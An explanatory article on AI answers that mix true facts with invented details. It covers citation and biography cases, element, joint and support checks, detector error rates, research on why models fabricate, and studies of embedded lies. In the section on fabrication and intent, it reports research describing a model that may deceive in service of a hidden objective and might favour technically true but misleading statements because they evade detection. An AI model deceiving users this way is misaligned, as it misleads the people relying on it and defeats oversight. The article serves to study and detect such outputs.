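# Detecting AI outputs that mix true facts with plausible fabrication

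## What is a partly fabricated answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of that text is false, and people usually call the false parts hallucinations. Often only part of an answer is false. For example, the person exists and the date is right, but the quotation is invented. A partial fabrication is an output in which some details are true and at least one detail, or the connection between details, is invented. Lenders face a similar problem with synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal data, and some of their methods carry over to text.

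Here is a short answer of the kind a chatbot might give, made up for illustration:

> In a 1974 study in *Memory & Cognition*, the psychologist Endel Tulving asked 214 night-shift nurses to learn lists of words. Those who slept soon afterwards recalled more words than those who stayed awake.

Tulving was a leading researcher on human memory, and *Memory & Cognition* is a real journal. But Tulving never ran this study, and the figure of 214 is made up. Suppose a reader splits the answer into elements (details that can each be checked separately) and looks up each one.

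| Element | Test, taken alone | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endel Tulving | Did a psychologist of this name study memory? | Yes |
| *Memory & Cognition* | Does a journal of this name exist? | Yes |
| 1974 | Had the journal started by then? | Yes, in 1973 |
| Lists of words | Did memory researchers of the time use them? | Yes, constantly |
| Sleep after learning helps recall | Do sleep researchers report this effect? | Yes |
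| 214 nurses | Is the number right? | Nothing to compare it with |

Five of the six details pass. The sample size doesn't fail either, because it could only be disproved by checking the study, which doesn't exist. A reader who stopped here would probably trust the answer. Searching for one article with all of these properties reveals the fabrication, because the journal's 1974 volume contains no such article.

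A real case had nearly the same structure. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report cited a study of adolescents in *JAMA Pediatrics*, giving the volume and issue and listing the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author. Keyes does work on adolescent mental health, and the journal is real. But Keyes told reporters that the paper did not exist, and the issue contained no study with that title, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*. NOTUS did not trace the citation to an AI system, though the same check would work on an AI-generated citation.

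### Five forms

Partial fabrications differ in where the fault sits, and a check that exposes one form can be useless against another.

- An invented element inside a real record. A lawyer defending Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked Claude to format a citation for a journal article. The result had the correct link, volume, pages and year but a false title and false authors, and the law firm's manual check missed it, as Dyos (2025), in *Lawyer admits ‘embarrassing’ mistake after Anthropic’s Claude made up a source*, reported.
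- Real elements from different records, joined. Google's AI-generated search summary blended the biography of the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with that of another man with the same surname, and so described MacIsaac as a sex offender.
- A real source that does not support the claim. The "Make America Healthy Again" report cited a review as showing that therapy works as well as psychiatric medicine or better. One of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that it had not included psychotherapy at all.
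- True facts arranged to imply something false. "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" misleads if John had made the decision before the fight. The example comes from Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*.
- An uncheckable detail among checkable ones. Imagine a biography of a chemist with the right birthplace, university and employer, which adds that the chemist chose the profession on a train journey at the age of nine.

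The MacIsaac case shows how much damage wrongly joined facts can do. A First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert after its leaders read the summary (The Globe and Mail, *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation*, 2025). MacIsaac sued Google for defamation and ended the suit in August 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026). Citations can go wrong in the same way. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) uses the term "chimeric reference" for a citation whose parts are plausible and partly real but together describe a publication that does not exist.

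An invented element can do similar harm. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it invented a story in which he had murdered two of his sons. The privacy organisation noyb, which filed a complaint over the case, pointed out in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the story also correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children. Anyone who knew him a little could have confirmed those details.

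One document can combine several forms. Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, sorts the faults in legal filings by type. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers had relied on ChatGPT, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law. The Tulving answer also combines forms, linking a real person to a real journal through a study that never took place and adding a number that nobody can look up.

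Partial and complete fabrication are hard to separate. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of fabricated citations in papers at a large AI conference, defines total fabrication as a citation with no correspondence to reality. Its first example is an article on virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a false identifier and a false link, but the journal it names, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, exists. Under a strict reading of the definition, almost every fabricated citation is only partly fabricated, so a more useful measure is how many details a reader can confirm before finding a false one.

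### Three checks

An element check tests whether one element, on its own, is real or correct. A joint check tests whether several elements belong to the same person, work or event. A support check tests whether a cited source says what the answer claims it says. The first two checks need an authoritative record, meaning an entry in a register that people trust for the purpose, such as a journal's table of contents or a court's list of decisions. A support check needs the source's text.

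*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) describes a similar sequence for dissertation examiners. The examiner first searches for the cited work by title or identifier, then compares the authors, year, venue and page numbers with the entry found, and finally reads the cited passage. The paper matches these steps to three levels of severity: works that don't exist, citations that mix valid and false details, and accurate citations to works that don't support the claim. Because reading takes far longer than checking citation details, Ali and Elawady advise examiners to read the cited passages only for a sample, starting with the citations that support the dissertation's main claims.

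The Tulving answer passes its element checks and fails the joint check. A support check catches a different kind of error. Tulving and Donald Thomson published a paper in *Psychological Review* in 1973 about the cues that help people retrieve words from memory. If an answer cited that paper as evidence that sleep improves recall, the names, journal and year would all be right and would belong together, so only someone who read the paper would find that it doesn't support the claim.

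Whether a test counts as an element check or a joint check depends partly on how finely one divides the sentence. *Better Together* (Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on sentences written to mix true and false claims. One of them states that the Eagles broke up in 1976, the same year that Mao Zedong died. Mao did die in 1976, but the band broke up in 1980. If a checker splits the sentence into names and a date, every element is real, and the date is correct for Mao's death. The error shows only if the checker keeps "the Eagles", "broke up" and "1976" together as one claim.

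The sentence about John and Marilyn passes all three checks as they stand, because the fight and the decision both happened, both involve the right couple, and a source could confirm each. But readers infer the order of events, and usually the cause as well. A checker would have to write down what the sentence implies ("the fight came before the decision") and then test that.

### Three outcomes

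A checked detail is confirmed if the evidence supports it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and unresolved if the evidence does neither.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, use these three verdicts under other names and date each one, because facts change. For example, they mark the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee as refuted as of 15 February 2026, because a source states that users currently pay nothing. The claim could become true if Japan later introduced a charge.

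A failed search doesn't show that a claim is false. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write encyclopedia articles and then checked the claims, with a separate verdict for those that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. For citations, İlter also distinguishes a work that every completed lookup failed to find from one for which a lookup broke down. Neither result alone proves that the work doesn't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, points out that a missing match can come from a gap in the index, a badly parsed title or odd formatting. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and the reference also contained verifiably false bibliographic details.

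A work's absence from a record refutes a citation only if the record is complete. An empty search result is weak evidence, since the search engine may never have indexed the work. But a journal issue's table of contents is a complete list, so an article missing from it did not appear in that issue. The Tulving study therefore counts as refuted once someone has gone through the 1974 volume.

The detail about the 214 nurses can't be confirmed or refuted on its own. If a checker counts such unresolved details as confirmed, the answer passes every element check, but if it counts them as refuted, it will reject a lot of honest work that contains an obscure detail.

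### Counting a detector's mistakes

Those two errors have standard names. A false positive is a genuine item that the detector flags as fabricated. A false negative is a fabricated item that it lets through. ("Positive" here means that the alarm went off, which is rarely good news for the author.)

Suppose a detector checks 100 citations, 10 of which are fabricated. It flags 8 of the fabricated citations and 9 of the 90 genuine ones, giving 2 false negatives and 9 false positives. Its recall, the share of fabricated citations it catches, is 8 out of 10. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8 out of 17, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

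If the same 10 fabricated citations were among 1,000, the detector would still catch 8 of them and flag a tenth of the genuine ones. But a tenth of 990 is 99, so only 8 of its 107 flags would be correct. The difference is the base rate, the share of checked items that are fabricated, which fell from 10% to 1%. A detector that seems to perform well on a test set where half the items are fake can therefore be close to useless when most items are genuine.

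A detector's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per element or per answer. Suppose a detector checks each of the six elements in an answer separately and wrongly flags a true element 5% of the time. If those errors are independent, an entirely true answer has about a 26% chance of getting at least one false flag.

Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, and the user picks the cut-off above which an item counts as suspect. Raising the cut-off gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. To compare such detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector gives a random bad item a higher suspicion score than a random good one. Suppose two fabricated citations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fabricated citation scores higher in five of the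 six possible fabricated-genuine pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The AUC doesn't take the base rate into account, so even a high AUC doesn't show what share of flags will be correct in practice.

### Fabrication and intent

None of these definitions mentions the model's intent. In everyday English, "fabrication" suggests a deliberate lie, and the lawyer in the Claude case used the word that way when she called the false citation "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority", as Dyos reported. In the sense used for AI outputs, the citation was still a fabrication because Claude's output gave the wrong title and authors for the article.

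In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the information and have filled in something plausible. Or training may have rewarded it for agreeing with users, and this user seemed to believe in the supplement. Or the model may be pursuing some objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false claim serves. The model's answer is the same in all three cases, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difference is "not a property of the output itself".

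Researchers disagree on what counts as "deception." *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reserves the word for a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. Shi and colleagues apply it to any output that systematically induces false beliefs, whatever the cause. "Partial fabrication" avoids the dispute because a model can mix true and false details without aiming to deceive. The citation to the Tulving article is false whatever the model intended, because the article isn't in the journal's 1974 volume.

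Intent does matter when repairing the model, since better training signals may cure a habit of filling gaps but do little about a hidden objective. Intent may also affect the form a misleading answer takes. Shi and colleagues suggest that a system that aims to deceive might favour statements that are technically true but misleading, because those are the hardest to detect and penalise.

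## Why do language models mix facts with fabrication?

A language model writes a citation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, and the software picks one. If the training text contained a famous paper's title thousands of times, nearly all the probability goes to the correct continuation. Page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists, so many numbers may be about equally likely. The software picks one anyway, and the reader can't tell it from a number the model has memorised.

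Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Niimi asked the model, which had no access to search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, and told it to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Niimi then checked the 100 results by hand. Only 15 were entirely correct. Seventeen matched no known paper, and the remaining 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong.

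One of the 68 was a well-known 2020 conference paper, "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks". GPT-4.1 gave the right title and first six authors, but placed the paper in volume 11 of a journal, in 2023, with made-up page numbers. Volume 11 of that journal did come out in 2023. Each token depends on the ones before it, so even the invented details can agree with one another.

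GPT-4.1 got more of a paper's bibliographic record right when other papers had cited it more often. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations rose, but co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had around 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citations, and Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. The proposed explanation is that the model learns details better when they are repeated, and blogs and lecture notes often mention a paper's title and first author but seldom its volume number. This is plausible, though citation counts only approximate how often something appeared in the training text, and 100 references is a small sample.

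Models sometimes fabricate details even when the papers involved are well known. GPT-4.1 also produced a citation for "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which combines author names from two heavily cited papers on the subject with a subtitle that belongs to neither. Niimi thinks the model had merged several similar records, much as Google's summary merged two men called MacIsaac.

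### Accuracy by field

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine models for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time on 50 computer-science topics in eight citation styles, for a total of about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all. Each reference had five fields: authors, title, year, venue (the journal or conference) and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication).

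A program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, by DOI if it had one and by title otherwise. If the lookup failed or some fields disagreed, another model, GPT-5.4-mini, searched the web. This step was meant to identify genuine works that OpenAlex had missed and papers that exist both as a preprint and as a journal article. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

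The table shows how often each field was correct when the prompt asked for 15 references. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the strongest model overall.

| Field | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Range across the nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 13.1% | 3.4–13.3% |
| Title | 40.2% | 10.9–40.2% |
| Year | 40.6% | 21.5–40.6% |
| Venue | 38.6% | 12.5–38.6% |
| DOI | 53.5% | 6.4–53.5% |
| Total (apparently, every field correct) | 8.0% | 0.4–8.0% |

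Authors were the weakest field for every model, perhaps partly because a list of names offers more chances for error than a year does. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a separate test of newer models, in which author accuracy was 90.7% when only the first author's surname had to match and 79.6% when every surname did. So the low author scores don't necessarily mean that the models usually named the wrong first author.

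If errors in the five fields were independent, Qwen2.5-32B would get all five right about 0.4% of the time (the product of the five percentages), but it did so 8.0% of the time. Roughly three in five of its references with correct authors were correct in every field. The model apparently reproduces all five fields for some papers and only some of the fields for others.

The title was right in 40.2% of references but everything was right in only 8.0%, so about a third of the model's references had a real title next to at least one false detail. A search for the title would find a real paper for each of these. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) reports that 14% to 95% of the citations collected from 13 models were invalid, but the study compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors counted as valid.

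The DOI accuracy figures may be too high. The lookup started from the DOI, so a real DOI belonging to another paper may have counted as correct. Qwen2.5-32B got the DOI right more often than the title, so at least 13% of its references paired an accepted DOI with a wrong title.

Asking for more references made the models less accurate. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, for example, got 57.1% of titles right when asked for 5 references and 32.5% when asked for 15. Across all models, the first two references in a list were more reliable than the rest. Citation style made no measurable difference. Models retrained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the originals. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of references with every field correct fell from 2.9% to 0.4%.

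All nine were modest-sized open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they answered from memory. Their error rates are a poor guide to those of a leading chatbot with web search. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three stronger models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with search switched on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full bibliographic entry. The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Most of the errors were omissions, with 10.1% of fields left out, 1.8% invented and 1.0% taken from a different paper.

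The models still relied on memory even when they could search. Their accuracy was 92.7% for much-cited papers and 65.0% for recent ones that they were unlikely to have seen in training. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93% to 41%.

### Signals inside the model

Chen and colleagues also looked for traces of these errors inside Qwen2.5-32B. They fed finished references back into the model and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each of its 64 layers computes for each token. For each field, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from those numbers whether the field is wrong. They wanted to see whether errors in different fields look alike inside the model, whereas other researchers use probes to flag invented details for users.

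Probes mostly don't transfer between fields. Each probe had an AUC between 81% and 92% on its own field but between 46% and 59% on any other, which is close to guessing. For example, a probe trained to detect false authors was nearly useless on false years.

The model may store authors, titles and years separately, so it can have one and lack another. This would fit Niimi's results, but the probes can't prove it. A probe finds a pattern that accompanies errors, and that pattern needn't be where the model stores the fact. A probe trained on names might also fail on years just because the hidden states for digits look different, even if the model had a common signal for guesses. And the probe for years worked best at layer 2, before the model has done much processing, so it may have learned little more than which years tend to be wrong. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a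 Mistral model, the probes carried over between fields noticeably better.

The team then tested whether individual neurons caused the errors. Out of about 1.77 million neurons, they found between 30 (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles) whose activity correlated with errors in a given field, and they changed the strength of those neurons while the model wrote new references. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, and switching them off raised it to 82.8%. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%.

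These results are weaker than they look. Switching off the neurons for years and venues made those fields less accurate, by 2 and 6 percentage points respectively. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of 6 points is about six references. The team switched off random neurons for comparison, which lowered accuracy on every field, but the paper describes no matching test of amplifying random neurons, so some of the collapse in title accuracy may come from general damage to the model. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero. Either those neurons do more than help write titles, or the author field depends heavily on the title the model has just written.

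### A familiar name

A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer, as chatbots often do. In 2025 Anthropic studied how this works in one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers divided the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept, and traced how these strengthen or suppress one another. One group of features pushes the model towards saying it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user addresses the assistant, and features for well-known people and topics suppress them.

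The researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name, so nothing suppressed its default of declining to answer, and it replied that it had no definite record of such a sports figure. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the features for Jordan suppressed the default and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers then repeated the Batkin question while artificially activating the features for known answers, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

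A model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous member of Anthropic's team.

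The Karpathy answer joins two real elements that don't belong together, and the mechanism behind it suggests why such answers are common. The question contains a real name, and because the model recognises that name, it answers instead of declining, even though it doesn't know the detail requested. If other models work the same way, invented details should be most common in answers about people who are famous enough for the model to recognise but not for it to know the details.

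Anthropic's evidence comes from a handful of prompts and one model, and the researchers had to push the features well beyond their normal strength to change the answers. In one test, activating the features for unknown names failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The known-name circuit is probably part of the explanation, with other parts still missing.

### Facts that appear only once

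The default refusal comes from the later stages of training. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport instead of a question, the model completed it with "Pickleball".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a base model, one trained only to predict text, will make such errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. They use the model to classify statements, labelling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that when the model writes freely, its error rate is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate on a test set of half true and half false statements. So if nothing in the training text separates true statements of some kind from false ones, the model will write false ones.

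Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern predicts them. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there exactly once. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of the birthday statements in new text would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A model that imitates such text faithfully will state birthdays for those people too, and with 365 possible dates it will nearly always get them wrong.

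In simplified notation, the theorem for facts of this kind is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies. With *s* at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point. The model's error rate is therefore at least 19% minus *δ*.

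A larger *δ* allows a model to avoid hallucinating. Training a model to predict text pushes *δ* towards zero, but later training can raise it again, for instance by making the model say "I don't know" more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

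They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, from 2001. ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but gave a false title and the year 2002. DeepSeek and Llama got the title, year and university wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, acknowledges that publications tend to appear more than once in training data, so the theorem's statistical argument does not explain why models invent references. Invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Niimi's results suggest a partial answer, which is that perhaps each field of a reference should be counted separately, since a paper's title may appear hundreds of times and its page numbers only a few. This is a conjecture, because neither Niimi nor Chen and colleagues counted how often each field occurred in the training text.

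### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to make them admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by answering. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. The same scoring gives a model no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail, which is how it would avoid mixing fabrication with fact.

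Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, with one point for a right answer and a loss of nine for a wrong one. At exactly 90% confidence the expected gain is zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9), so answering raises the expected score only above that level. The argument about incentives is convincing, but they didn't train models with and without the penalty to measure how much difference it makes.

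Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built its AA-Omniscience test around the same concern. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

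Leading models differ widely on this measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, and it currently reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. When Astra didn't produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time, whereas Argon almost always declined or answered only in part. The size of the gap is approximate because the firm dropped questions that had become too easy in October, between the two measurements.

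A model can have a high hallucination rate even if most of its answers are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is those 12% divided by the 21% it didn't answer correctly, or about 57%. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates (8%).

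The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis. Other "hallucination rates" can't be compared with these because they can measure different things. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%, which is too far below 51% to be the same measurement.

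Kalai and colleagues wanted the main rankings to include penalties for guessing, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. Artificial Analysis partly does this in its main index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for another 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

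## Are partial fabrications harder to catch than complete ones?

Partial fabrications are probably harder to catch than complete ones for people who read an answer without looking anything up. For automated checkers, it depends mainly on which details they compare. Very few studies have compared miss rates for the two kinds. An often repeated estimate in lending is that conventional fraud models miss 85% to 95% of synthetic identities, but without a miss rate for complete fabrications, this doesn't show that partial ones are harder to catch.

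The usual argument is that partial fabrications are harder to catch because readers may stop checking once they find something real. A reader who recognises an author's name may not look up the paper, and one who clicks on a link and sees a real article may look no further. Someone who finds a real paper with a slightly different title will probably assume the difference is a typo. A search for a completely invented reference finds nothing, so the reader has no such reason to stop checking.

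People also seem to rely on signs that a mostly true answer may lack. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of AI users, 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign.

### A hundred citations that passed peer review

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* gives the most detailed count of partial and complete fabrications. In it, Samar Ansari classified 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found these citations in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

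| Ansari's class | Citations | Example | Ansari's rating of difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total fabrication | 66 | An article on virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe" | Easy |
| Partial corruption | 27 | Nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, with the wrong title, volume and pages | Hard |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | A paper on few-shot learning whose identifier belongs to a different paper | Very hard |
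| Placeholder | 2 | An author called "Firstname Lastname" | Trivial |
| Plausible invented title | 1 | A paper on interpretability by "Nanda, N." | Medium |

The difficulty ratings are Ansari's own judgement, and the outcome of peer review doesn't support them. All 100 citations passed review, including the two with placeholder text. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the NeurIPS board said it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations that year. Several experts still missed "Firstname Lastname", so they probably weren't reading the reference lists closely, and a reviewer who doesn't read the references will miss both partial and complete fabrications.

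The split between 66 and 27 is also uncertain. Ansari did all the coding alone, in three days, so there is no second coder to check the labels against. Each citation's main label records the fault a reviewer would notice most easily, and a second label records another fault. Ansari acknowledges that the boundary between total and partial fabrication can be ambiguous.

Some of the total fabrications also contain real details. One of Ansari's examples, an invented paper on automatic video annotation, has an identifier that opens a real but unrelated paper. The published counts imply that at least nine of the 66 total fabrications carried a real paper's identifier. Fifty had a plausible invented title as their second fault, which leaves 16, and only seven citations in the whole sample had a placeholder or partial corruption as their second fault. Other total fabrications named real conferences,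 and Ansari traced one to the reference list of an earlier preprint, so the model may have copied it.

Ansari also relied on GPTZero's verdicts and notes. The company sells citation checking, and another AI conference, ICLR, has hired it to screen submissions. GPTZero told Goldman that its tool is more than 99% accurate and that a member of its machine-learning team had reviewed every flagged citation. That review should have removed most of the wrongly flagged citations, but it couldn't catch fabrications the tool had missed.

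### Why caught fabrications can't settle the question

Even with perfect labels, the sample couldn't show which kind is harder to catch. A citation appears in it only if an author submitted it, the reviewers missed it and GPTZero then found it. The number in each class is the product of three quantities:

citations submitted × share missed by reviewers × share of those found by GPTZero

Only the final counts are known, which are the 66 complete and 27 partial fabrications that GPTZero found. The table gives four sets of hypothetical numbers that would each produce exactly those counts. The arrows run from citations submitted, to citations reviewers missed, to citations GPTZero found.

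| Scenario | Complete | Partial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers miss far more of the partial ones | 660 → 66 → 66 | 30 → 27 → 27 |
| Reviewers miss 60% of both | 110 → 66 → 66 | 45 → 27 → 27 |
| Reviewers miss far more of the complete ones | 73 → 66 → 66 | 270 → 27 → 27 |
| Reviewers miss 60% of both, and GPTZero finds a tenth of the partial ones | 110 → 66 → 66 | 450 → 270 → 27 |

Ansari infers from the counts that language models tend to invent citations outright instead of corrupting real ones. Niimi's test of GPT-4.1 found the opposite, with four times as many garbled versions of real papers as pure inventions. The two samples aren't directly comparable, since the NeurIPS authors may have used other models or corrected some of the errors, and Niimi also counted small mistakes such as wrong page numbers. But tools that search for fabricated citations would produce such a gap if they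 missed many of the partial ones, as in the fourth scenario.

At least one published search for fabricated citations was designed to check only their titles. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, extracted about 740,000 citations from 17,842 papers at language-processing conferences. Their program compared the titles with those in several databases and accepted any citation whose title was at least 90% similar to a real one, so a 60-character title could differ in six characters and still match. A citation with a real title and invented authors would therefore pass without further review.

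The team then checked the remaining candidates by hand. If they found a similar real paper, they counted the citation as fabricated only if at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. This is a sensible way to avoid accusing people over a slip, and Sakai and colleagues call their total of 295 affected papers a lower bound. But both rules mostly remove partial fabrications, so counting the two kinds in their data would make partial fabrication look rarer than it is.

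To compare detection rates for partial and complete fabrications, researchers must know in advance what is fabricated. They have to plant both kinds, or create the texts themselves, and then count how many of each kind people or programs find.

### People

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, came closest to testing this with readers of AI answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general-knowledge questions, confirmed that the answers were correct, and then had the model write two false versions of each. The "minor" version contained subtle fabrications, and the "major" version contained substantial, noticeable ones. In one example, the correct answer gave a colour as white. The minor version changed it to a "pale violet hue", while the major version changed it to "a brilliant shade of neon green" and added that space agencies were keeping this secret.

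Each of 419 American participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, of which six were correct, six contained minor fabrications and six contained major ones. Without a warning, they recognised 25% of the minor fabrications and 48% of the major ones. A warning that answers might contain inaccurate information raised these figures to 32% and 57%, without significantly lowering trust in the correct answers.

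Readers missed three-quarters of the subtle fabrications and about half of the blatant ones. This is the best evidence for the common belief that partial fabrications are harder to catch than complete ones, but it doesn't quite test that belief. Both false versions started from a true answer, so neither was a complete fabrication. Nahar and colleagues also designed the major version to be noticeable, so participants may have been reacting to its absurdity, regardless of how much of it was false. A complete fabrication can sound ordinary, as in Ansari's made-up example of an article on "financial forecasting" in the *International Journal of Financial Technology*, where the authors, article and journal are all fictitious.

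Psychologists have studied a related question for longer, because human liars also mix truth with falsehood. People are poor at spotting lies of any kind. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, cites a meta-analysis of 206 experiments in which people judged statements without help. They were right 54% of the time, identifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Because their accuracy is already close to chance, mixing in some truth can't lower it by much.

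Caso, Cavagnis and colleagues (2023), in *Cues to deception*, asked 78 students to describe a memorable day. A third told the truth, a third lied about either the morning or the afternoon, and a third lied about the whole day. The researchers counted "complications", such as a delayed train, which honest people tend to mention more often than liars do. Truthful accounts averaged 8.3 complications, half-false accounts 6.5 and wholly false accounts 5.0.

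That order fits the belief that partial lies are harder to spot, but only the difference between the truthful and wholly false accounts was statistically significant. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The students who were supposed to lie about everything rated how much they had lied at 75 out of 100 on average, so even the "complete" lies were partly true.

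A larger experiment points the other way. In *Embedding lies into truthful stories does not affect their quality* (Verigin, Meijer and Vrij, 2020), 111 people gave a statement that was true, invented, or true except for one part. The lies inside true stories did not differ in quality from the lies inside invented ones, and the statistical support for no difference was moderate to strong.

The two results are compatible. Caso and colleagues counted details across the whole account, so their count for a mixed story included honest details from its true half. Verigin and colleagues looked at the false part. Surrounding a lie with a true story apparently doesn't make the lie itself more convincing, but the true parts dilute the evidence for anyone who judges the account as a whole. This suggests checking an answer claim by claim, although neither experiment measured how well people can spot the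 lies.

*Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis* describes 2,088 true and deceptive statements in which participants marked where they had lied. A typical deceptive statement was about two-thirds true, and its language differed little from the truthful version.

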